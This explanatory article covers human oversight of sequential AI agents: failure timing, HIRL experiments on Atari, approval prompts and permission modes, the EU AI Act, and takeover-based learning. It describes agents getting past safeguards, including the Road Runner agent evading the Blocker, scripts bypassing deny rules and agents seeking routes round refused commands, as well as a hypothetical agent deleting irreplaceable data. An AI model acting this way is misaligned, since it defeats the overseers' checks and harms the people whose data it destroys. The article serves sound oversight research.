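# Human-in-the-loop oversight of risky decisions by sequential AI systems

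## What overseeing a risky decision in a sequence involves

A sequential decision system chooses actions one after another, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next. Examples include a program that plays video games, a delivery robot, and a language model that runs commands on a computer. The AI system that proposes and takes the actions is the *agent*. Human oversight means monitoring an AI system's task and intervening to reduce risk, and the person who does this is the *overseer*. Oversight matters most when some actions are irreversible.

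Suppose a language-model agent is asked to clear old files from a company's server. At step 1 it lists the folders. At step 2 it picks the wrong one, a folder called "archive" that looks like leftovers but holds the only copy of the company's past invoices. Steps 3 to 6 are harmless. The agent measures the folder, checks the dates on the files, writes a short script and tests it on an empty directory. At step 7 it deletes the folder, which has no backup. At step 8 it reports that it has freed 40 gigabytes.

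### States, actions and what the agent can see

The standard mathematical description of such a system is the Markov decision process. A *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what can happen next, which on the server means the folders, their contents and any backups. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as running a command. A *transition* is the change of state that follows, possibly with some chance in it. A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did, here perhaps the gigabytes freed. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, an early study of people intervening while game-playing agents learn, write the whole thing as

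$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $\mathcal{T}(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mathcal{R}(s, a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 61% as much as an immediate one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

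For agents that use software tools, *ProgAgent* (2026) splits the state into the environment (databases, workspace files and the tools themselves) and the agent's history, including its instructions, observations and reasoning so far. Step 2 on the server changes only the history, because the agent decides in its working notes which folder to clear. An overseer who watches only the disk sees no change until step 7.

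The agent, too, receives only an observation at each turn and not the full state, which makes this a *partially observable* process. Its observations included a folder name and some old dates, but not the fact that no other copy of the invoices existed.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats a chatbot that answers one question and stops as a degenerate case with a horizon of one, meaning that the episode ends after a single prompt and response. A person can read that response before relying on it. On the server, by contrast, the person overseeing step 7 has to judge a one-line command whose fault lies five steps earlier.

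### Errors a person can stop at the last moment, and errors that come earlier

The notation does not distinguish a disaster from a low score. Saunders and colleagues leave that distinction to the overseer, defining a catastrophic action as one that the overseer deems "unacceptable under any circumstances", even at the start of training. For example, driving too slowly is acceptable while a car is learning, but hitting a pedestrian is not. For agents already in use, it makes sense to add irreversibility to the definition, so that a *catastrophe* is an outcome that the overseer considers unacceptable at any time and that nobody can repair.

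Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if changing course just before it is enough to prevent it. In the game Pong, they declared the bottom strip of the screen off limits, and an agent about to enter it could still move up. By contrast, an agent about to lose a point often can't prevent it, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. Their experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

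The deletion at step 7 is locally avoidable because the invoices survive if a person refuses the command, even though the mistake happened five steps earlier. Suppose instead that at step 2 the agent also marks the folder as scratch space, and other programs on the server start overwriting its files. By step 7 the invoices are gone even if the person refuses the command. Intervening would have helped only at step 2, when the command looked like housekeeping.

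*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines this idea precisely for patient care. A state is a dead-end if and only if, for every available treatment, the next state is death or another dead-end with probability 1. If we replace death with lost invoices and treatments with commands, the altered example enters a dead-end soon after step 2, while the original does not enter one until the deletion.

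The best data on how early real agents go wrong come from coding agents that failed at their tasks, which is much milder than a catastrophe but unfolds in a similar way. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and carry on, whereas a traditional program throws an error at the point where it fails. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. Annotators marked three points in each run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median run reached these at step 7, about step 12 and about step 16. Going by those medians, an overseer who waits for a visible sign steps in about four steps after the point of no recovery. The models date from 2025, and "never recovered" means only that the annotators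 saw no recovery, not that none was possible.

Hindsight labels of this sort deserve some suspicion. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent many times from points along each run, and counted how often it now succeeded. The result is a value $V(h_t)$, the probability of success after step $t$ with the steps that remain. The cost of a step is then the drop

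$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

Suppose the server agent starts with a 0.9 chance of ending well. That chance falls to 0.2 at step 2, since the agent still sometimes notices the invoices in time, and to 0 with the deletion at step 7. Step 2 then accounts for 0.7 of the lost 0.9, or 78%, and the deletion for the other 22%. When Shen and colleagues asked four frontier models to read the failed runs and mark the first mistake, only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator with a software background named it in 2 of 30 runs. Finding the step that mattered is hard even with the full record of a run, and an overseer working in real time has only part of that record.

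Not every early mistake matters, either. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) annotated 50 failed runs and found 381 local errors, of which 331 were not the critical error that made the run fail. The agents later repaired 205 of those 331 (62%), so an overseer who halts the agent at every error will often interrupt it over one it was about to fix. In a larger collection of 486 failed runs, Qi and colleagues also found that the critical error often came in the middle of the run or late in it, because the agents spent their early steps gathering information. The "by step 7" finding therefore applies to one set of tasks.

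### How small risks add up

A long run gives a rare error many chances to happen. If each step goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, a run of $n$ steps is safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. A step that is 99.9% safe sounds fine, and over 100 steps it leaves about a 90% chance of no accident. Over 1,000 steps it leaves

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

For a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, the risk per step has to be about one in 100,000.

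Saunders and colleagues measured catastrophe rates in the game Road Runner, counting any death on the first level as a catastrophe. An agent without oversight died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. With oversight, first by a person and then by a program trained to imitate that person's decisions, the rate fell fiftyfold to 0.0001. At that rate, if the frames were independent, the agent would still have only a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 frames and a 37% chance of surviving 10,000.

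Real risk varies from step to step, which helps the overseer. Listing a folder carries almost no risk, but deleting one can do damage. If the server agent takes 1,000 steps and only ten are deletions, each 99% safe, the run avoids damage about 90% of the time, and a person has ten steps to review instead of 1,000. But reviewing only the deletions would miss the damaging step in the altered example above, because it did not look like a deletion.

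### What makes oversight effective

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. Under this definition, training the overseer or improving the interface is not itself oversight, though oversight may well fail without such measures. The seminar's working group on definitions saw oversight as the last layer of protection, which depends heavily on the other safeguards.

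Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

- **Knowledge of the situation** ("epistemic access"). The overseer knows enough to tell what to do and when. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary. But a person who sees only a delete command and a folder name at step 7 has every power to save the invoices and no reason to.
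- **Power to change it** ("causal power"). The overseer can affect the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives none, and neither does a working one if the deletion finishes before anybody can reach it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course and follow through. Lack of sleep undermines this, and so does boredom: Sterz and colleagues give the case of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
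- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. An administrator who has promised the boss 40 free gigabytes by Friday has a motive not to look too closely at the folder. An overseer with ill intent could use the position to do harm.

On this account, knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an overseer who lacks one of them is not responsible for the lost invoices, regardless of the job description. The conditions also interact. Time pressure, for instance, can reduce both knowledge and power, because a person with two seconds to answer cannot investigate and perhaps cannot reach the button.

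The definition relies heavily on the word "sufficient" without specifying how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different things, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That seems fair, but it means the four conditions work as a checklist for finding what is missing and can't be used to measure how much risk a given overseer removes.

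### Where a person can enter

In practice, oversight involves more than reacting to an agent or reviewing its output, the two activities that much of the writing on oversight describes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four forms of oversight work, based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents.

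Oversight can begin before the agent has a task. Some developers set limits through the agent's settings, files of standing instructions, or a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Others use the defaults. On the server, a rule confining deletion to the log folder would have stopped step 7 without anyone watching.

In the next stage, joint planning, developers drafted a plan with the agent, debated the design with it, and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. If the server agent's plan had named the folder it would clear, a person could have caught the error before the agent acted. The developers found it hard to know how much to spell out, since what is obvious to a person may not be to the agent. For example, people may not think to write "Don't touch the invoices."

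The developers rarely monitored the agent during a run. Most made no special effort to read its reasoning, and those who looked mostly skimmed. They relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Some who caught a mistake midway found that correcting the agent did not get it back on track, so one of them would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers talked about reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. One developer read and approved every line. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it.

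Review afterwards is useless for the invoices because they are already gone. The developers' reliance on it is reasonable because a person can still reject bad code before anyone uses it, but this does not apply to irreversible actions. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that so few people monitored because the tasks were small, so the findings may differ for longer tasks. They may also differ in other workplaces, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers.

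A person can oversee a run in progress in two basic ways. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) described them for weapons, separating robots that deliver force only on a human command from robots that act under an operator who can override them. More generally, a person is *in the loop* when an action waits for their approval, usually through an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. A person is *on the loop* when they watch the system and it acts unless they stop it. If the overseer is at lunch at step 7 and does nothing, an agent with a person in the loop waits, while an agent with a person on the loop deletes the invoices.

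### Two ways to get it wrong

A person or a *permission checker* may judge a proposed action. A permission checker is an automated judge, usually a language model, that allows or blocks actions in a person's place. Either judge can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of prohibited actions that the judge allows, and the *false-block rate* is the share of permitted actions that it blocks.

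Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 should be blocked. A checker that lets 2 of the 20 through has a miss rate of 10%. If it also blocks 49 of the other 980, its false-block rate is only 5%, but 49 of its 67 blocks are mistakes, and a user could understandably lose patience with it. Overall accuracy is no guide here, because this checker gets 949 of the 1,000 actions right, while one that approves everything gets 980 right and has a miss rate of 100%.

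Reducing the number of dangerous actions that an overseer misses usually increases the number of safe actions it blocks. Saunders and colleagues trained a program to stand in for the human overseer. It scored each action for danger and blocked those above a threshold. Their procedure was to start with a very low threshold, accept that it would block many safe actions, and raise it only until the agent could learn the game.

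The miss rate also affects how likely a long run is to finish without harm. If one step in 1,000 would do harm and the overseer misses 10% of those, a run of 1,000 steps avoids harm about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without oversight. To reach 99%, the overseer must miss no more than 1%.

There are five main views on where the person should stand in all this:

- A person should approve each risky action before the agent takes it.
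- A person should watch the agent work and step in when something is going wrong.
- The agent should act alone for the most part and decide for itself when to hand a decision to a person.
- People should set the limits in advance and leave an automated checker to enforce them.
- A person in the loop gives false assurance, because the approval looks like a safeguard and often is not one.

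## The case for a person approving each risky action

Supporters of this approach want a person to approve every irreversible action before it happens. If an agent proposes deleting invoices from a company's server, for example, the invoices stay there until somebody approves the deletion. The company therefore doesn't have to trust the agent, because a bad proposal does no damage by itself. If the invoices are deleted, the company also knows who approved it.

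A fixed rule can also stop a deletion, but a person can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes permission, which blocks actions that a rule forbids, from authority, which requires the right person to make an informed judgement about a consequential action before it runs. A rule against deleting anything outside the log folder is a matter of permission, and it protects the invoices only if somebody thought to write it. A bookkeeper who sees a proposal to delete "archive" might remember what is in it.

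Saunders and colleagues went further in 2017, arguing that an agent's safety during training could be guaranteed only if a person, or an equally reliable automated overseer, watched its actions and was ready to intervene. They considered letting the agent practise in a simulation, but thought that nobody could simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks involving people. They also considered having the agent start by copying a person's demonstrations. That helps, but any departure from the person's behaviour can be unsafe, and further training can introduce new dangerous behaviour.

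Human approval works only if the agent cannot bypass it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that language models learn from text with many examples of people and AI systems evading oversight, so an agent may do the same even when its instructions forbid it. Telling the agent to "ask before deleting" is therefore weak protection, and the software that carries out its commands has to block each deletion until a person approves it.

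### How an approval prompt works

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, does it this way. The model can only request an action, and the program around it decides whether to run the action, refuse it or ask someone. Anthropic documents the order in which the program checks each request:

1. *Hooks*, which are scripts that the user or developer has added, can refuse the action.
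2. *Deny rules* refuse anything on a forbidden list, whatever the other settings are.
3. *Ask rules* send matching actions to a person, even in modes that would otherwise let them through.
4. The *permission mode*, a setting for the whole session, may approve the action.
5. *Allow rules* approve anything on a pre-approved list. Commands that only read files also pass here, with no rule needed.
6. Whatever remains goes to a person, or to a function that a developer wrote to handle the decision.

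In Manual mode, the prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. On the server, the agent could list the folders, measure one and check its dates without a prompt, because those commands only read data. The person would probably see prompts when the agent writes its script (step 5), when it tests the script on an empty directory (step 6), and at step 7. The actions at steps 5 and 6 are harmless, and the person would be right to approve them.

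If the agent does the deleting at step 7 through its script, the prompt may show the script's name and not the folder's, and the person would have to open the script to find out what it deletes. A script can also get around rules. Anthropic notes that a deny rule on a folder stops the agent's file tools and ordinary shell commands from writing there, but a script that opens files itself still can. And if the person was pleased with the test at step 6 and put the script on the allow list, step 7 would run with no prompt.

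Other modes require fewer approvals. In "accept edits" mode, which Anthropic offers to people who would rather review changes afterwards, the agent can edit files and run the ordinary delete command inside its working folder without asking. If "archive" is inside that folder, the agent can delete it with that command without approval. The script would still need approval because it isn't on the list of ordinary file commands. In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan, which a person approves before any editing starts. One approval option also lets the agent carry out the plan without routine prompts, so the person approves a description of the work and sees few of the actions.

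Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described an earlier default in which a person had to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic called this safe, but said it meant that nobody could start a large task and walk away. By November 2026, interactive sessions normally started in auto mode, where a permission checker reviews the actions. Users can still choose manual mode, and it is the default for organisations that use the settings for American health-privacy law. If an action in manual mode needs approval and there is no person or other means to give it, the program refuses the action. Anthropic also tells users not to treat auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations". That advice is close to the view of this section, which is that a person should approve each risky action rather than every action.

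Other companies' agents have similar settings. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes an agent for data work that asks the user before using tools that touch their machine, code or account. Its "bypass" setting turns off these requests for every action. Snowflake warns that the agent can then make destructive changes without asking.

In all of these products, a person consents only to the actions that the settings send to them for approval. A company that adopts this view therefore still has to decide which actions are risky, usually in advance and by type of command. Deletions are an obvious category for the server, but that category would miss the scratch-space marking in the altered example.

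A person can judge a risky action better if they see what led to it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate program, a "policy engine", that pauses a high-risk action, shows a responsible person the relevant steps that led to it, and records the decision. A bookkeeper who saw that the agent had picked "archive" because it looked like leftovers would have a much better chance of catching the mistake than one who saw only a delete command. The policy engine also becomes a target, because an attacker who took control of it could approve prohibited actions.

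### An early test in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues built their scheme for agents that learn by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by rewards. They named it HIRL, for human intervention reinforcement learning. The person sits between the agent and the game, and each step goes as follows:

1. The agent looks at the current state $s$ and proposes an action $a$.
2. The person sees both before anything happens.
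3. If the action is acceptable, it goes through. If it would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe action $a^*$ to the game instead.
4. After a block, the agent receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of the reward it would have had.
5. The program stores the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

Those stored decisions become training data for a classifier called the Blocker. Once the Blocker does well on examples it has not seen, it permanently takes over from the person.

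Two of the researchers oversaw an untrained agent for 4.5 hours in a slowed-down game, looking at every frame. They then paused the game to train the Blocker, and ran the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker overseeing it. Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so they chose outcomes to treat as catastrophic: entering a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, dying on the first level of Road Runner, and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders.

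In Pong, the safe substitute was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent received a penalty and chose again.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold but still occurred at a rate of 0.0001 per frame.

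The Pong result is some evidence that the overseer does not have to trust the agent. Saunders and colleagues attached the same Blocker to agents with different designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped every attempt to enter it.

Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by going on to the second, which is harder. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another: it ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably seen little like this in training, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent got past the Blocker without needing to understand it, by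 trying things at random and repeating what raised its score.

The researchers then checked the labels on the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker. Twenty minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. Many of the deaths therefore came from mistakes in the human decisions, even though the people making them had designed the experiment and only had to recognize when a cartoon coyote was about to catch a bird.

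### Why a penalty alone was not enough

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large enough penalty could teach an agent to avoid catastrophes without anyone having to block them. After the period of human blocking, they left a comparison agent free to cause catastrophes and penalised it each time. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty well above anything the agent could earn in a game, so that a catastrophe was never worth it.

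That agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them. For Pong, the researchers traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to lose old lessons as it learns new ones. Once the agent learns to avoid the forbidden zone, it stops receiving penalties for entering it, but its network keeps changing as it learns from the rest of the game. It eventually forgets to avoid the zone, enters it again, and has to relearn from the penalty.

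Another possible explanation was that the agent picked its actions partly at random and sometimes got unlucky. To separate the two explanations, the researchers counted how often the trained Pong agent *tried* to enter the zone, with randomness on or off and with learning on or off. The table gives attempts per game.

| How the agent chose its action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
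| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its highest-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Stopping the learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. In a standard agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

The best experimental argument for blocking risky actions is probably that an agent still in training can forget what it learned and return to an action it had been trained to avoid. A block stops the action even then. However, the evidence comes from one small network learning one game, and an agent whose training has finished does not forget in this way because its network no longer changes.

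### What the human time costs

Saunders and colleagues also worked out why their method would not scale. The time a person must spend watching is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

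$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The total is this low because a beginner blunders constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds},$$

or about 110 days of watching around the clock. At eight hours a day that is 333 working days, all to teach a program that a paddle should keep away from the bottom of the screen. A careful agent might still need a Blocker, because nobody can be sure that its good habits will carry over to a new setting. But the more careful the agent is, the longer the person waits to see anything go wrong.

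Blocking can also hide the examples the person needs to see. In Space Invaders, after the person stopped the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed at the left edge of the screen, where it had learned it would not get a penalty, and rarely went near the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples this way would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

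Human oversight looked impractical for harder games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can die by walking off a ledge, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge, and a person would have needed at least a year to watch them. The researchers suggested several ways to reduce the time, such as Blockers that learn from fewer examples and agents that seek out the catastrophes early on. They also suggested calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar or dangerous situation, but the system that decides when to call must then never miss a new type of catastrophe.

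### What has changed for language-model agents

At the time of the 2017 experiments, an agent began by pressing buttons at random and could learn that an action was disastrous only by taking it, or by trying to and getting blocked. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from text, including what a delete command does and why companies keep their invoices. It can still delete the wrong folder, as the server agent does, but it doesn't need to make that mistake repeatedly to learn that it is harmful.

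The Blocker, which stood in for the human overseer, learned only from one person's decisions about one game. The permission checker in Claude Code, which has a similar role, is by default a general language model that can judge a command it has never seen without needing 120 labelled disasters. This mostly removes the largest term in the cost formula, the wait for enough catastrophes to learn from.

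The remaining drawback is the total time a person spends answering prompts. Suppose that checking a command properly takes 30 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for a glance at Pong. If the server agent takes 1,000 steps and asks about all of them, the checks take 8 hours and 20 minutes, and the person might as well clear the server by hand. If it asks only about the ten deletions, they take five minutes. Approval can therefore take very little time if something first sorts the actions well. But the time saved is worth little if the person gives each prompt only two seconds, a problem covered in the later section on whether people catch dangerous actions.

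Software agents are better suited to approval than games in one important way. Saunders and colleagues said their scheme requires an environment slow enough for a person to intervene, and they had to slow Atari down. A file server doesn't need to be slowed down, because it stays as it is until the agent acts. A delivery robot in the middle of a road is different, because waiting is also an action and may be a dangerous one.

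In HIRL, each block came with a penalty that changed the agent's future behaviour. Refusing a command today ordinarily affects only the rest of that session and doesn't train the underlying model. The agent then looks for another way to finish the job. This is often what the person wants, but it resembles the Road Runner agent looking for a new way to die. Anthropic's auto mode brings in the user if the agent keeps trying actions that the checker has blocked.

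### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III lists the uses, which include remote biometric identification) or because it is part of certain regulated products (Annex I). The main oversight duties are in two articles and fall on different parties.

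Article 14 is mostly about design, and so concerns the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The measures must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in, or specify measures for the user organisation to carry out. Either way, the overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to

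- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without checking it enough;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its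 use. Otherwise, they may organise the work as they like.

These articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. Understanding and interpretation give the overseer knowledge, and the stop button and the authority to use it give the overseer power. Neither article mentions the overseer's motives. The administrator who promised the boss 40 free gigabytes could be competent, trained and fully authorised, and might still approve a risky action to keep that promise.

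Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring a person to approve each risky action in only one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the match. EU or national law can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require approval before each action, and it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to stop it.

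None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, citing delays with technical standards and with setting up national authorities. The wording of Article 14 did not change. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, which will affect some robots. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

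### What the law leaves open

Many agents fall outside these duties. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies Article 14 only to agents that the Act classes as high-risk, and an assistant that tidies a file server most likely isn't one. A company also can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding an approval prompt. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this is because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

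For agents that are covered, it is unclear whether the oversight Article 14 describes is achievable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the article assumes overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. Deleting a folder that has no backup can't be reversed, and stopping the deletion midway leaves half the invoices, which is hard to call a safe state. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* concludes that providers may have to design for oversight before the agent acts, since the law requires oversight to be effective and reacting to an agent may not be. An approval prompt is one way to do this, because it comes before the harm.

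The Act also doesn't specify how much approval is enough. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats a pause for human approval as a direct implementation of Article 14, but adds that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". That seems right, because a reviewer who gets 1,000 prompts is unlikely to consider each one carefully.

Langer and colleagues include a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who lists more open questions, including when oversight counts as effective and how to apply it to more autonomous agents. Private users have no oversight duty under the Act, so a product like a smart toy may have no deployer to assign an overseer. Systems that only perform a "preparatory task" are exempt, but it is unclear how far this exemption extends. An agent that only drafts a list of folders to delete could be preparing a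 decision, or making it if the person always says yes.

Technical standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail, and a company that follows an officially adopted standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standard on transparency and human oversight was only a newly approved project in March 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), a notice from Serbia's standards body. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

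## The case for a person watching and stepping in

Supporters of this view think that having a person approve every step removes most of the speed that makes an agent useful. They would let the agent run while a person watches. If something goes wrong, the person does a *takeover*: they take control, fix the problem and hand control back.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied web-browsing agents that took about 13 seconds per step on set tasks. At that pace, 1,000 steps take about 3.6 hours. If a person spends 30 seconds checking each step before it runs, the total rises to almost 12 hours. If the person watches the agent instead, it doesn't have to wait, but the person still spends 3.6 hours at the screen unless they watch several agents at once.

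A person watching the run can also notice and object to things that would never trigger an approval prompt, such as the scratch-space marking in the altered server example.

### What happens in a takeover

A takeover has five stages. The times below are assumptions for a person watching the server agent.

1. **Notice** that something may be wrong (2 seconds).
2. **Understand** the situation, for instance by checking what is in "archive" (10 seconds).
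3. **Decide** whether to step in (3 seconds).
4. **Act** by stopping the agent and correcting the mistake (1 second to stop it).
5. **Return control** once the agent can safely continue.

The first four have to fit into the time before the harm becomes irreversible:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Here they add up to 16 seconds. If the person first notices the problem when the delete command starts at step 7, and the deletion takes four seconds, they are too late to save the invoices. If they notice at step 2, when the agent picks the folder, they have five steps, or about 65 seconds at 13 seconds per step, to stop the deletion. Watching therefore works best when the person can follow the agent's reasoning as well as its commands.

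Returning control has no such deadline, but it can go wrong too. If the person moves the invoices to a new folder without telling the agent, the agent may find them there and mistake them for leftovers again. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that correcting their agent midway did not get it back on track.

### How takeovers teach

A takeover also produces a training example, and robotics researchers have built several methods on this.

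The simplest way to learn from a person is to copy demonstrations. The learner sees the situations an expert met and learns to predict what the expert did. But a small mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow and so makes another mistake. Suppose it errs on 1% of steps and never recovers from an error. On average, it then spends about 37 steps off course in a run of 100, and about 114 in a run of 200. In the worst case, the damage grows with the square of the run's length.

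Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in 2011 to fix this. It works in rounds:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The learner now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it can recover from any error within five steps, the same 1% error rate leads to at most about five bad steps per 100, and their total number grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

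But in DAgger the expert labels the learner's states without necessarily taking control, so a car may have to drift towards a ditch before the expert can say how to steer away from it. HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, lets the person decide when to take over. The person watches, takes the wheel when the car seems to be getting into trouble, steers it back to safety and lets go. The learner trains on what the person did while in control. This is much safer, but the learner gets no corrective examples for dangers that the person doesn't notice.

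Later robot systems learn more from each takeover. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Sirius still learns mainly by imitating the person, but it treats a takeover as both a correction and evidence of how far the person trusts the robot, and weights the recorded experience accordingly. RLIF and HIL-SERL use reinforcement learning, so the robot learns from rewards and not only by copying corrections. RLIF treats a person stepping in as a negative reward, much like the penalty for a blocked action in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments, so the person needs to recognise trouble but doesn't need to be good at fixing it. HIL-SERL keeps one store of demonstrations and another of everything the robot does. It puts human corrections in both and trains the robot on a mixture of the two.

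### Letting a program decide when to step in

HIL-SERL needs a skilled operator to watch throughout training. Lin and colleagues' system, UniIntervene++, gives most of this job to a second program, which repeatedly chooses who controls a robot arm. It can choose the robot's own learned policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or "CodePolicy", a task-specific plan made of simple movements and gripper actions. The chosen controller runs for $k$ steps, and the program then receives the score

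$$R = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j} - c_{\text{help}} - c_{\text{dur}} \min\left(\frac{k}{K}, 1\right).$$

The first term is the discounted task reward. The term $c_{\text{help}}$ penalizes using either form of assistance, and it is zero when the robot's own policy runs. The last term penalizes running long, up to a cap set by $K$. The program learns from these scores which controller to choose in each situation.

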